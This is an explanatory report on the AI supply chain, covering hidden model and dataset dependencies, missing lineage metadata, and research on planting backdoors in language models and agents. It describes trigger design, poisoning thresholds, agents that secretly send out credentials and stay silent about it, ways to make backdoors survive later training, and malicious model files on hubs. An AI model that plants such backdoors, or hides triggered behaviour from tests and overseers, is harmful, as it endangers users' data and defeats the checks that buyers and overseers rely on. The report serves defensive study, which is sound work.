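# Backdoored and outdated AI components: how hidden dependencies carry flaws into production

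## What is an AI system assembled from, and why are some parts hard to see?

The AI supply chain is the models, datasets and software from which developers assemble AI products. Like the supply chain of ordinary software, it includes libraries written by strangers, but it also includes parts whose behaviour comes from training rather than written instructions. A component is any part of a product that its makers did not make themselves, such as a model, dataset, adapter, configuration file or software package. A component can bring a flaw into the product, and the makers may never learn of it because they often do not know that the component is there.

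Developers reuse models largely because training a big one is expensive. *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (Jones, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that training Llama-2-70B, a language model from Meta, took 1.72 million hours on graphics processors. So most developers start from a pre-trained model, one that somebody else has trained, and use it as it is or adapt it. They usually get it from a model hub, a site where people publish and download models and datasets. The largest hub is Hugging Face. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) counted 2,942,466 public models there. About 1.15 million of them dated from 2025, compared with about 100,000 from 2022.

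### The parts of one product

A company might have an assistant that searches its documents. When an employee asks about parental leave, the assistant finds the relevant passages, and a language model uses them to write an answer. The company's engineers wrote the web page and a few hundred lines of code that join the pieces, but nearly everything else came from outside the company.

The language model's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers (often billions) that it learns in training. In this case, a research group made the model by fine-tuning a large laboratory's base model, which means training it further on new data, here a collection of questions and answers about documents. The product therefore depends on the base model and on the datasets used to train both models. The assistant never opens the base model's files or any of those datasets, which affect the product only through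 the fine-tuned weights.

The fine-tuned model was too large for the company's server, so the company downloaded a quantised version that a volunteer had made and uploaded under a separate account. Quantisation stores a model's weights at lower numerical precision so that it can run on cheaper hardware, possibly with some loss of accuracy. Separate uploads are normal practice, and Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* advises publishers to put quantised versions in their own repository and link them back to the original. The engineers also added an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour without changing its original weights. A contractor had trained this adapter to make the answers cite their passages.

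Finding the passages requires another model, a text-embedding model, which converts text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The company ran all its documents through this model once and stored the results in an index. Each new question goes through the same model, and the software looks up the nearest entries in the index. All of this depends on the software that runs the models and searches the index, which in turn depends on other packages.

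The weights arrive as files, mostly in one of three formats. Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving objects, and a pickle file can contain instructions that run when a program loads it, so attackers can use one to run their own code. Safetensors holds only the numbers and a short description of their layout. GGUF, the format of the volunteer's file, packs the weights and the model's metadata into a single file. Hugging Face's *GGUF* explains that the format supports many quantised number types, which lets large models run on local machines.

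A model's lineage is the chain of models and datasets used to produce it. Whatever went into a component is upstream of it, and whatever people make from it is downstream. The assistant's quantised file is the last in a chain of three models: base, fine-tuned and quantised. *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation* (Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues, 2024) mapped the declared relations among 760,460 models on Hugging Face in July 2024 and traced 53,151 such chains. The most common length was three models, the median was four, and the longest chain had 40. In about 83 per cent of the chains, the owner of the last model owned none of the others. A company that trusts the publisher of a file it downloads is therefore usually also trusting several other parties it did not choose.

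### How much software comes along

The software alone is more than anyone could read. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) measured a reference stack of 48 open-source projects. To build it, they listed the jobs an AI system needs done, from collecting data and training to serving answers and monitoring. They had a language model propose projects for each job, kept only those that a primary source confirmed were used in production, and fixed each at a released version. They then used ordinary package managers to identify each project's dependencies.

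The 48 projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies. Including the dependencies of those dependencies brings the total to 11,508 packages. The projects contain 82.6 million lines of code and the inherited packages add another 309 million, so there are nearly four inherited lines for every line an operator chooses directly. More than half of the directly chosen code (51 million lines) belongs to shared infrastructure such as containers, build systems and monitoring, where a compromise can reach training and serving at the same time.

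A product like the document-search assistant would run only some of these projects, since the stack covers every job from data collection onwards. But the count is also too low, because it misses some components. Cesarano and Monperrus did not follow the indirect dependencies of C and C++ code, and their dependency graph leaves out things a program needs only while running, such as graphics drivers. It also leaves out models and datasets, because the figures come from package managers, which do not track them.

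### Why ordinary dependency tools miss the models

A conventional software project lists the packages it needs, with their versions, in a manifest file. A package manager reads the file and fetches the packages and everything they depend on in turn. Security tools can check the same file against lists of known vulnerabilities. For the document-search assistant, this works well for the software but not for its other parts, as the table shows.

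| Component of the assistant | Where an engineer can find its name |
|---|---|
| Software that runs the models | The project's manifest file |
| That software's own packages | The package manager's output |
| Quantised file, adapter, embedding model | A text string in the code, or a setting on the server |
| Fine-tuned model | The volunteer's description of the quantised file, if it gives one |
| Base model | The research group's description of the fine-tuned model, if it gives one |
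| Training datasets | The descriptions of both models, and frequently nowhere |

A program typically loads a model by passing a name such as "bert-base-uncased" to a loading function. A dependency tool treats that name like any other text. The name may not appear in the code at all, because the program can take it from a configuration file or the command line when it starts.

In *Software Dependencies 2.0*, Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied how projects handle such dependencies. The title is their term for dependencies on models, whose behaviour comes from learned numbers and not from source code. They started with 28,575 code repositories known to load models from two hubs, sampled projects with at least 100 stars (GitHub's measure of popularity), and kept the 401 that used a model for their core function. In the code as it stood in February 2024, they found 1,059 uses of 381 different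 models.

About 52 per cent of the projects used more than one model. In 37 per cent of all projects, some of the models were interchangeable alternatives for the same job. In 23 per cent, some were complementary, doing different jobs as the assistant's language model and embedding model do. Interchangeable models make it harder to compile a list of parts, because the code offers several and a setting on the particular machine decides which one runs.

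Most projects did not fully document their models. In 58.9 per cent of projects, the models' names appeared only in the source code. Another 20 per cent named some of their models in a configuration file or in the README, the introductory text of a repository, and 21.2 per cent named all of them there. Documentation was complete in 13.5 per cent of projects with several models, compared with 29.5 per cent of projects with one.

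Even fewer projects, 47 of the 401 (12 per cent), specified a model's version, and all of them did so in the code itself. Hugging Face keeps every past state of a model's repository and identifies each one, called a revision, by a hash. A developer can pin the model by naming the exact revision to load, so that later changes by the publisher have no effect. The sample consists of popular open-source projects from early 2024, and companies with stricter internal rules may do better. But the sample leans towards well-kept projects, and the loading function does not require a version.

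### Ancestry in optional fields

Even if the company's engineers find every model name in their code, they still have to learn what those models came from. On Hugging Face, that information belongs in the model card, a README file with structured metadata at the top. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the `base_model` field names the parent model or models, and the `datasets` field names the training data. Publishers fill in these fields by hand or through their upload software, but they can also leave them empty. Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* recommends model cards but notes that they "are not a requirement when publishing models".

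Many publishers do leave them empty. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) collected the metadata of all 1,922,385 models on the hub in August 2025. Only 7.1 per cent declared any training dataset, and 29.6 per cent declared a base model. A year earlier, Stalnaker and colleagues had found 9.9 and 15.4 per cent, so the share declaring a base model nearly doubled while the share declaring training data fell. Upload tools that add metadata automatically may explain part of the rise. The lack of declared training data also limits what outsiders can investigate. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), an audit of licences along the chain, could follow only models that declare their data.

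The figure is low partly because the hub is full of exercises and abandoned experiments. Stalnaker and colleagues found 5,660 models named after a single toy task, landing a simulated spacecraft. Models with more than 100 downloads are a fairer guide to what a company would encounter, but of the 97,940 that Erfan and colleagues examined, only 39.35 per cent came with dataset information. Reading the model card's text doesn't help much either. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) reports a manual check of 379 language models whose metadata listed no dataset, and only 12 per cent named one there.

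A filled-in field can also be wrong or useless. Stalnaker and colleagues could not match 34,159 dataset references to any public dataset on the hub. In 16,477 cases a publisher gave a base model's name without its owner. One such name, "roberta-base", belonged to the well-known original and to 39 other models. References do not update when an owner renames a model, which had happened to 596 models. In 675 cases a publisher listed a model as its own parent. In the resulting map, 83.5 per cent of models had no link to any other. Some of these will be true originals, but the map contains only what publishers declared, so a model without parents looks the same as one whose publisher left the field blank.

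In a survey reported in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), 36.0 per cent of people who publish models and 22.1 per cent of people who use them pointed to missing links from a model back to its parent models. The study concludes that people rarely trace lineage because the documentation is incomplete, not because they lack interest.

### What the weights do not show

If a manifest is missing, a programmer can still open the source code and see what it calls, but model weights can't be read this way. Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish symbolic artefacts, such as scripts and configuration files, whose behaviour a person can work out by reading them, from trained artefacts, whose behaviour nobody can infer from inspection alone. The assistant's quantised file is a long list of numbers, and you can't tell from any of them which documents the model was trained on. Even someone with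 the data and the budget to rebuild the model couldn't check it that way, because two runs of the same training procedure produce different weights.

Components also depend on one another in ways that no file records. An adapter works properly only with the exact model it was trained on, and an index is valid only for the embedding model that produced its entries. If the company's engineers replace the embedding model but forget to rebuild the index, the assistant may keep running, return less relevant passages and write fluent answers from them. The engineers would see no error message, and response times would look normal.

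### Planted, outdated and unlicensed components

Three kinds of flaw travel along these chains. A planted flaw is one that someone added on purpose. It may be malicious code in a file or package, or a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a model shows only under a chosen condition, called the trigger. An outdated component is one that its maker has superseded, corrected or withdrawn while downstream products still use the old copy. This is called staleness. An unlicensed component reaches the product without the permission it needs, for instance because someone along the chain dropped a requirement to credit the author or a ban on commercial use.

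These flaws can come from an attacker, the passage of time or a careless upload, but the product passes its tests with any of them present. The tests compare the assistant's answers with the expected ones. If the volunteer's file contains a backdoor, the assistant still answers every test question correctly as long as none of them includes the trigger. If the research group withdrew the fine-tuned model last month over an error in its training data, the company's copy still behaves as it did when it passed the tests. If a dataset's licence forbids commercial use, the assistant's answers are unaffected. To find any of these flaws reliably, the engineers need to know who made each component, what they made it from and what has happened to it since, but publishers often leave this information out.

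## How does a backdoor get into a model's weights?

Training sets a model's weights, so the usual way to plant a backdoor is to change the training data. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, showed how well this works on image classifiers. They imagined a user who pays an outside party to train a model and accepts it if it is accurate enough on images that party has never seen. To fool such a user, they added altered copies of some images to a standard collection of handwritten digits, each with one bright pixel in a corner and a false label. They did this for all 90 pairs of true and false digits. The trained networks gave the false label to at least 99.91 per cent of new images with the bright pixel, while their error on ordinary images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

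The same method worked on a road-sign detector. The detector read more than 90 per cent of stop signs bearing the trigger, a small sticker, as speed-limit signs. It made the same mistake on a photograph of a real stop sign that the researchers had marked with a yellow Post-it note.

### What makes it a backdoor

Suppose that *x* is an ordinary input, *t(x)* is the same input with the trigger added, and *B* is the behaviour the attacker wants. A model has a backdoor if it meets three conditions:

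- the probability of *B* given *t(x)* is high;
- the probability of *B* given *x* is close to zero;
- the model does about as well on ordinary inputs as an honestly trained one.

Researchers estimate the two probabilities by counting:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{triggered inputs on which } B \text{ appears}}{\text{triggered inputs tested}}$$

$$\text{false triggering rate} = \frac{\text{clean inputs on which } B \text{ appears}}{\text{clean inputs tested}}$$

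*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) tests backdoored agents, which are language models that act by issuing commands on a user's computer. The agents work normally until the system date reaches a chosen year. From then on, they carry out each request and also send the user's credentials to the attacker. One agent with 8 billion parameters (weights) did this on 997 of 1,000 triggered requests, an attack success rate of 99.7 per cent, and on 6 of 1,000 clean requests, a false triggering rate of 0.6 per cent. It issued the right command on 89.3 per cent of clean requests, compared with 87.5 per cent for a model trained in the same way without the poisoned examples.

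Pallakonda and colleagues put a backdoor into agents by training them on two copies of each of about 9,000 conversations. The poisoned copy differed from the ordinary one only in the year and in one extra command. Training adjusts the weights to make the example responses more probable, and the model can fit both copies well only by making the command depend on the year. The agents also learned not to mention the command, because the reply in each poisoned copy came unchanged from the original conversation and did not mention it.

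The ordinary examples in the training data keep the backdoor behaviour hidden. In 161 training runs, the researchers varied the numbers of poisoned and ordinary examples separately. When the poisoned examples did not outnumber the ordinary ones, 31 of the 36 models that acquired the backdoor showed the behaviour on at most 2 per cent of requests without the trigger. When the poisoned examples did outnumber the ordinary ones, only 7 of 27 models stayed within that limit.

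A benchmark without the trigger tests only the second and third conditions, and a well-made backdoor meets both. If a benchmark has 1,000 questions and the false triggering rate is 0.6 per cent, about six answers will be odd, too few to change the score noticeably. The poisoned 8-billion-parameter agents scored, on average over 18 benchmarks, between 0.1 points below and 0.6 points above the model they started from. The 4-billion-parameter versions lost about six points, which a careful buyer might have noticed, but a lower score has many possible causes and isn't specific evidence of a backdoor.

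### Who is in a position to plant one

An attacker's options depend on the kind of access they have. The document-search assistant described earlier is vulnerable to all three kinds in the table.

| Access | What the attacker controls | Who has it, for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing text that others scrape | The text, but not whether anyone collects it | Anyone who can post on the web |
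| Supplying fine-tuning data | Some of the examples, but not the training | Contributors to the question-and-answer collection |
| Supplying or editing finished weights | The data, the training and the final numbers | The research group, the volunteer who quantised the model, the contractor who trained the adapter |

### Scraped text and the 250 documents

Language models first go through pretraining, a long stage of training on text mostly from the public web. Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of this text, such as 0.1 per cent. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption.

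The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the larger models were trained on far more clean text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, producing 72 models.

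The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document consisted of some ordinary text, the trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining, before any fine-tuning. They measured it by perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. They had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and counted a rise in perplexity of more than 50 as a successful attack.

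With 250 documents the attack succeeded at every size, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. With 100 documents it failed at every size. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so their share of the largest model's training data works out as follows:

- 250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 poisoned tokens
- 13 billion parameters × 20 tokens = 260 billion tokens in total
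- 420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.0000016, or 0.00016 per cent

The same documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the 12 billion tokens used to train the 600-million-parameter model. The attack still worked when their share was less than a twentieth of that.

If the attack had required 0.1 per cent of the training tokens, the attacker would have needed about 7,100 documents of this length for the smallest model and about 155,000 for the largest, and developers could have protected themselves just by collecting more text. If 250 documents are enough at any size, more text gives no protection and adds places where an attacker can publish. Anthropic nevertheless argues in its own account of the study that the finding helps attackers less than it seems to, because their main difficulty is getting any of their text into the training data, and an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could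 simply make that page longer.

Souly and colleagues checked the result with a different behaviour, switching from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint halfway through its original run, and varied the poisoned share from 0.1 to 5 per cent. Attack success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The models mostly ignored phrases that only resembled the trigger. When many poisoned examples fell into the same batch (the group of examples behind a single update of the weights), the model needed more of them to learn the backdoor. The researchers suspect that learning the behaviour takes a certain number of separate updates, which would help to explain why the count matters.

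The researchers note that their largest model had 13 billion parameters, that the backdoor behaviours were simple, and that they did not establish whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

### What changed in 2026

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautioned in August that planting gibberish does not prove that 250 documents could install a complex policy for stealing data in a frontier model. In October, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant something closer to such a policy: downloading and running an attacker's script. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then used clean data to train each one into an agent that issues commands. They counted a prompt as a success if the command appeared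 in at least one of 32 attempts, reasoning that a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times.

With 250 poisoned documents, the success rate was zero at every model size. With 2,500, the best result was 1.4 per cent of prompts. When 0.1 per cent of the training text was poisoned (about half a million documents, by the paper's figures), the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the command on 92.7 per cent of prompts if the trigger was an ordinary kind of file path and 10.5 per cent if it was a rare string of characters. On a single attempt, the rates were 50.9 and 1.8 per cent. The 92.7 per cent rate came from documents that stated the rule in plain prose, while documents written as sample conversations produced only 3.2 per cent.

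So the number of poisoned documents needed is not always 250. It is less clear whether harder behaviours also need a near-constant number, only a larger one. Hu and colleagues gave all three model sizes 50,000 documents with the rare trigger, and the success rates were 0.6, 20.8 and 0.8 per cent from the smallest model to the largest. These rates didn't track the number of poisoned documents, which stayed the same, or their share of the training data, which fell as the models grew. But each rate comes from a single run, and repeated runs at the 0.1 per cent level varied widely, so these results don't settle the question.

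An attacker also has to get the poisoned documents into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the odds of doing this by posting comments on other people's web pages. In a sample from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, 3.4 per cent of pages had comment sections. When the researchers replaced real comments with poisoned ones in copies of those pages, 71.9 per cent survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those survived the filters for format, language and quality. Together, these rates imply that an attacker would succeed on about 0.13 per cent of the pages tried. To get 250 poisoned pages into the training data, the attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which is within reach of automated posting.

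That sum makes the two results seem to fit together better than they do, because the comments averaged only 37.5 words, whereas the documents in the 250-document study averaged 1,680 tokens. 250 comments would therefore contain only a small fraction of the poisoned text. Graf and colleagues tested whether text in the style of such comments affects a model, using statements that favour one company over a rival. With 0.1 per cent of tokens poisoned, a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the favoured company in 71.5 per cent of comparisons, against 52.5 per cent for a clean model. After instruction training, the gap between the poisoned and clean models shrank to 2.6 percentage points.

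Some other datasets are easier to reach because they consist of web addresses rather than the content itself. An attacker can buy addresses whose owners have let them lapse and replace the content there. According to the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), poisoning 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, a large image dataset, this way would cost about 60 dollars.

### Fine-tuning data

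An attacker who supplies fine-tuning data can plant a backdoor without waiting for a web crawler to collect poisoned text. Souly and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model that normally refuses harmful requests. Their training sets combined harmless instructions, harmful requests with refusals, and an equal number of harmful requests with the trigger and a compliant answer. The number of poisoned examples again largely determined the outcome, even when the total rose from 1,000 examples to 100,000. One model trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96 per cent of harmful requests containing the trigger. It refused every harmful request that contained neither the trigger nor a similar phrase, but complied with 7 per cent of those containing a similar phrase.

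They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service. They needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to make it switch to German on more than 80 per cent of triggered questions, whether the full set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The number also depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. With a set of 1,000, it ranged from 20 to 90 as the learning rate changed.

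Pallakonda and colleagues confirmed in 2026 that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but they found a higher threshold. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed their credential-stealing backdoor, even when those examples made up almost half the data. Success became common from about 1,000.

In those runs, clean data helped hide the backdoor but did not help install it. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found a case where a backdoor formed only after they added clean data. They told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, all for a user with the same first name. The lists contained no German. Earlier research had found that such lists can still pass on a habit to another copy of the same model, but a copy fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German.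 They then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on this mixture answered in German 72.0 per cent of the time when a prompt contained the first name, and never when it contained a different name or none.

Longer training does not explain the change, because the same number of training steps on the poisoned lists alone still produced no German. More poison did not have the same effect either. Twenty times as many poisoned lists, with no clean ones, produced German at most 4.0 per cent of the time. The pattern also appeared in three other settings, including a small image classifier.

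| Planted behaviour on triggered inputs | Poisoned examples only | Mixed with clean examples |
|---|---|---|
| Answering in German, learned from number lists | 0% | 72.0% |
| Writing like a person of the 19th century, learned from obsolete bird names | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Giving misaligned answers, learned from examples of gaming a test | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Reading a marked digit as a 7, learned from mislabelled digits | 9.8% | 60.5% |

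They attribute this to ambiguity in the poisoned lists. Each list involves both the number task and the first name, so training could tie the German habit to either. The task makes up much more of each example, and tying the habit to it takes a smaller change to the weights. The habit then doesn't appear in ordinary conversation, which has no number lists. Clean lists contain the same task without the German habit, which leaves the name as the only thing that predicts the habit.

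Clarke and colleagues put this into a simple regression model. The share *L* of the planted behaviour that appears on triggered prompts is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Here *n_p* and *n_c* are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists tying the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. The researchers chose values of 50 and 1,500 to illustrate the idea. With these values, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give 1 ÷ (1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3 per cent. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples gives 1 ÷ (1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or about 76 per cent. That is near the measured 72 per cent, but the agreement doesn't test the formula because the constants were only illustrative. A better test is whether unrelated clean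 data (*q* = 0) has no effect, as the formula implies. When the researchers replaced the clean number lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared. In the experiment on gaming a test, however, general instructions still had a weak effect.

The formula does not account for a second model that learned the habit from about 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean data. The language models were also small, and nearly all the training used adapters. Even so, the finding undermines the precaution of testing a purchased dataset by training a model on it alone. An engineer might find nothing wrong, then create the backdoor by merging the dataset with the company's own clean examples. Screening the examples also has limits. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

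### Finished weights

Someone who publishes finished weights is in the strongest position to plant a backdoor, because they control the whole training process and can test the result before release. Near the threshold of 750 to 1,000 examples, Pallakonda and colleagues trained four models on identical data with different random seeds. Attack success rates ranged from 23 to 99.7 per cent, although the models' training losses were almost the same. Someone who poisons web text has to accept the result of the developer's training run, but a publisher can repeat the training and release the version in which the backdoor works best. The publisher also doesn't need advanced methods, since ordinary fine-tuning gave an attack success rate of at least 99.6 per cent, and a further stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded the hidden command changed it by no more than 0.2 points.

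A publisher can also edit the weights directly. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in their road-sign detector that responded only to the trigger, and multiplied the weights leading into them by 20. They then retrained the detector on Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. After retraining, the edit had lowered accuracy on signs with the trigger from 61.6 to 45.1 per cent, and on ordinary signs from 74.9 to 68.3 per cent. The edit therefore strengthened the backdoor but also made it easier to notice.

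### Backdoored weights in real use

In every experiment described so far, the researchers made the poisoned models themselves. The malicious models that security researchers have reported on public hubs work differently, and neither of the following two attacks involves any trained behaviour. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* describes a model from March 2026 that people downloaded 108 times in three days. It contained no real weights, only a 10.2-kilobyte file whose code gave an attacker control of the computer that loaded it. The security company Rapid7 also found attackers using model files on Hugging Face to install remote-control software.

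None of these sources documents a backdoor that an attacker trained into a model people were using. This is limited reassurance, because nobody can read weights the way an analyst reads code, so investigators would find fewer backdoors than malicious files even if both were equally common. But real cases may also be rare, since an attacker who can take over a computer with a 10-kilobyte file has little reason to train a backdoored model.

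## Does a backdoor survive when someone builds on the model?

Developers rarely use downloaded weights unchanged. A backdoor in the base model behind the document-search assistant would have to survive fine-tuning, quantisation and the addition of an adapter to reach the company's employees. Fine-tuning on clean data usually weakens a backdoor without removing it, and later reinforcement learning changes little. Combining models, or training one to imitate another, tends to remove ordinary backdoors but not ones designed to last. Quantisation can switch on behaviour that nobody could observe beforehand.

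### Why clean data puts little pressure on a trigger

Clean datasets seldom contain the trigger, so fine-tuning on them does little to directly correct how the model responds to it. The backdoor may still fade, because fine-tuning changes weights that the model uses for both ordinary and triggered inputs.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, describe this effect with an approximation. The backdoor loss *L_b* is low when the model gives the planted response a high probability on triggered inputs. Its gradient *g_b* is the direction in which a change to the weights raises that loss fastest, *g_c* is the corresponding gradient for the clean examples, and *η* is the learning rate. One update on clean data changes the backdoor loss by about

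$$\Delta L_b \approx -\eta\,(g_b \cdot g_c)$$

If the two gradients are unrelated, their product is near zero and the backdoor stays as it was. If they point in opposing directions, the product is negative, the loss rises and the backdoor weakens. The researchers measured a negative product in all three backdoored models they started with, which fits the weakening they later saw. But the formula covers only one small step of fine-tuning, which takes thousands of steps.

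Clean examples weaken a backdoor more when they happen to contain the trigger. Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MetaBackdoor*, using the length of the input as the trigger, which ordinary text can match by chance. They mixed correctly labelled examples of the trigger length into the poisoned training set. A backdoor tied to one exact length worked on 96.9 per cent of triggered inputs with 20 such examples, and on 78.1 per cent with 100. The success rate of a backdoor that responded to any input above a certain length fell only from 98.0 to 94.9 per cent. The clean examples were part of the original training, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would weaken the backdoor if added in a later round.

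### Coding agents after two rounds of training

Zhan and colleagues tracked a backdoor through the two stages developers commonly use to turn a language model into an agent. They used coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. The backdoor made an agent upload a credentials file when a particular comment appeared in the code or task description it was reading.

Acting as the unsuspecting developer, the researchers then fine-tuned each model for 3,000 updates on 5,000 records of successful software repairs. They followed this with 150 steps of reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks and training makes high-reward behaviour more likely. The agent earned full reward for fixing the problem and partial reward for a patch that resembled the correct one. No task appeared in both the attacker's data and the developer's fine-tuning data. The researchers tested every model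 on the same 100 half-finished jobs with and without the trigger.

| Model size (parameters) | Attack success before the developer's training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

The changes during reinforcement learning amount to one job in 100 and could easily be chance. The rates probably stayed stable because the trigger never came up in the practice tasks, so the agent never lost reward for issuing the planted command. In a second test, where the trigger appeared as early in the job as possible, the 30-billion-parameter agent's rate rose from 6 to 12 per cent during reinforcement learning, while the 7-billion-parameter agent's stayed at 2 per cent. The researchers do not know what caused the rise or whether it would happen again.

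The largest model is also less of a threat than it appears in the table. Planting the backdoor cut the number of benchmark tasks the model solved from 101 of 300 to 20, and a buyer who compared it with the original would have noticed the drop.

More clean training can weaken a backdoor, depending on the data. When Zhan and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter model another 3,100 updates on the same repair records, the attack success rate fell only from 20 to 17 per cent. A further 3,100 updates on 4,871 records the model had not seen reduced it to 2 per cent. However, the new records came from failed repairs, so their novelty may not explain the drop, and the experiment does not show that the agent still did its job as well.

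A supplier can also deliberately make a backdoor more likely to survive. On the 7-billion-parameter model, Zhan and colleagues increased the backdoor's success rate after fine-tuning from 20 to 74 per cent, and its success rate after reinforcement learning from 20 to 76 per cent.

Earlier studies had found similar persistence. In the best known, *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), models with a backdoor that made them write vulnerable code kept it through reinforcement learning meant to make them helpful, honest and harmless, according to Zhan and colleagues. In *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert and colleagues, 2025), reinforcement learning could make agents better at their ordinary work while leaving the attack success rate essentially unchanged.

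### Low success rates and repeated attempts

A success rate of 2 per cent may sound like a repair, but an attacker who can place the trigger in many files gets many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

For *p* = 0.02 and *n* = 35, this gives 1 − 0.98³⁵ = 1 − 0.493, or about 51 per cent. At 20 per cent per attempt, four attempts give 59 per cent.

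The estimate of 35 jobs assumes that their outcomes are independent. Zhan and colleagues had each agent always choose its most probable next token, so the same input would produce the same command every time. In their test, 2 of 100 different jobs set off the backdoor, so the attacker would need 35 different jobs, not 35 repetitions of one. Similar jobs may all fail together. The 2 per cent rate is also a rough estimate because it rests on only two cases, and a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 7 per cent.

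### Overwriting an unknown backdoor with a known one

A developer who knew the trigger could train the model to ignore it. Without knowing it, a developer could plant a second backdoor with a known trigger, train the model to ignore that one, and hope that the original disappears too. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested this method in 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

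The original backdoors made an agent take actions such as deleting files, transferring money or emailing an outsider. Their triggers were the user's location, the user's network address, the language of the request or a formal writing style. The defender's backdoor always had a different trigger and action. It failed to take hold in 15 of the experiments. The results for the original backdoor in the other 100 are below.

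| State of the original backdoor after the first step | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Erased: the original action had almost disappeared | 56 |
| Rerouted: the agent still recognised the trigger but no longer took the original action | 19 |
| Persistent: the original action still followed at least half the time | 15 |
| Partial: the action followed less often, but had not disappeared | 10 |

In 8 of the 19 rerouted cases, the original trigger set off the defender's planted action at least half the time. That action was still harmful in the experiments because both backdoors used the same list of harmful actions, but a real defender would choose a harmless one.

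The second step, unlearning the known backdoor, removed most of the surviving backdoors. When Huang and colleagues trained the agent simply to carry on with the user's task, the original backdoor's success rate ended below 5 per cent in 21 of 22 runs. When they trained it to acknowledge the known trigger and refuse the harmful action, the rate ended below 5 per cent in 14 of 18 runs. These 40 runs included disproportionately many backdoors that the first step had already weakened, so the method might do less well on a more typical set.

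Attackers can also plant several backdoors at once. When a model contained two to four, the first step erased about 36 per cent of them instead of 56 per cent. Unlearning the defender's backdoor then removed the original backdoors in 19 of the 21 cases tested.

Traces of the backdoor remained even after successful removal. The researchers used a technique that estimates which output words each layer of the network is promoting. In one repaired model, the original trigger no longer produced a money transfer and the agent behaved normally, but words connected with recognising the trigger still ranked among the ten most strongly promoted at some intermediate layers. This doesn't prove that the old behaviour could return, but it does mean that a clean test result is not evidence that training has restored the original weights or anything equivalent to them. According to Huang and colleagues,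 *Sleeper Agents* had earlier found that adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke the bad behaviour, may teach a model to recognise its trigger better without removing the behaviour.

### How far the 8-billion-parameter results generalise

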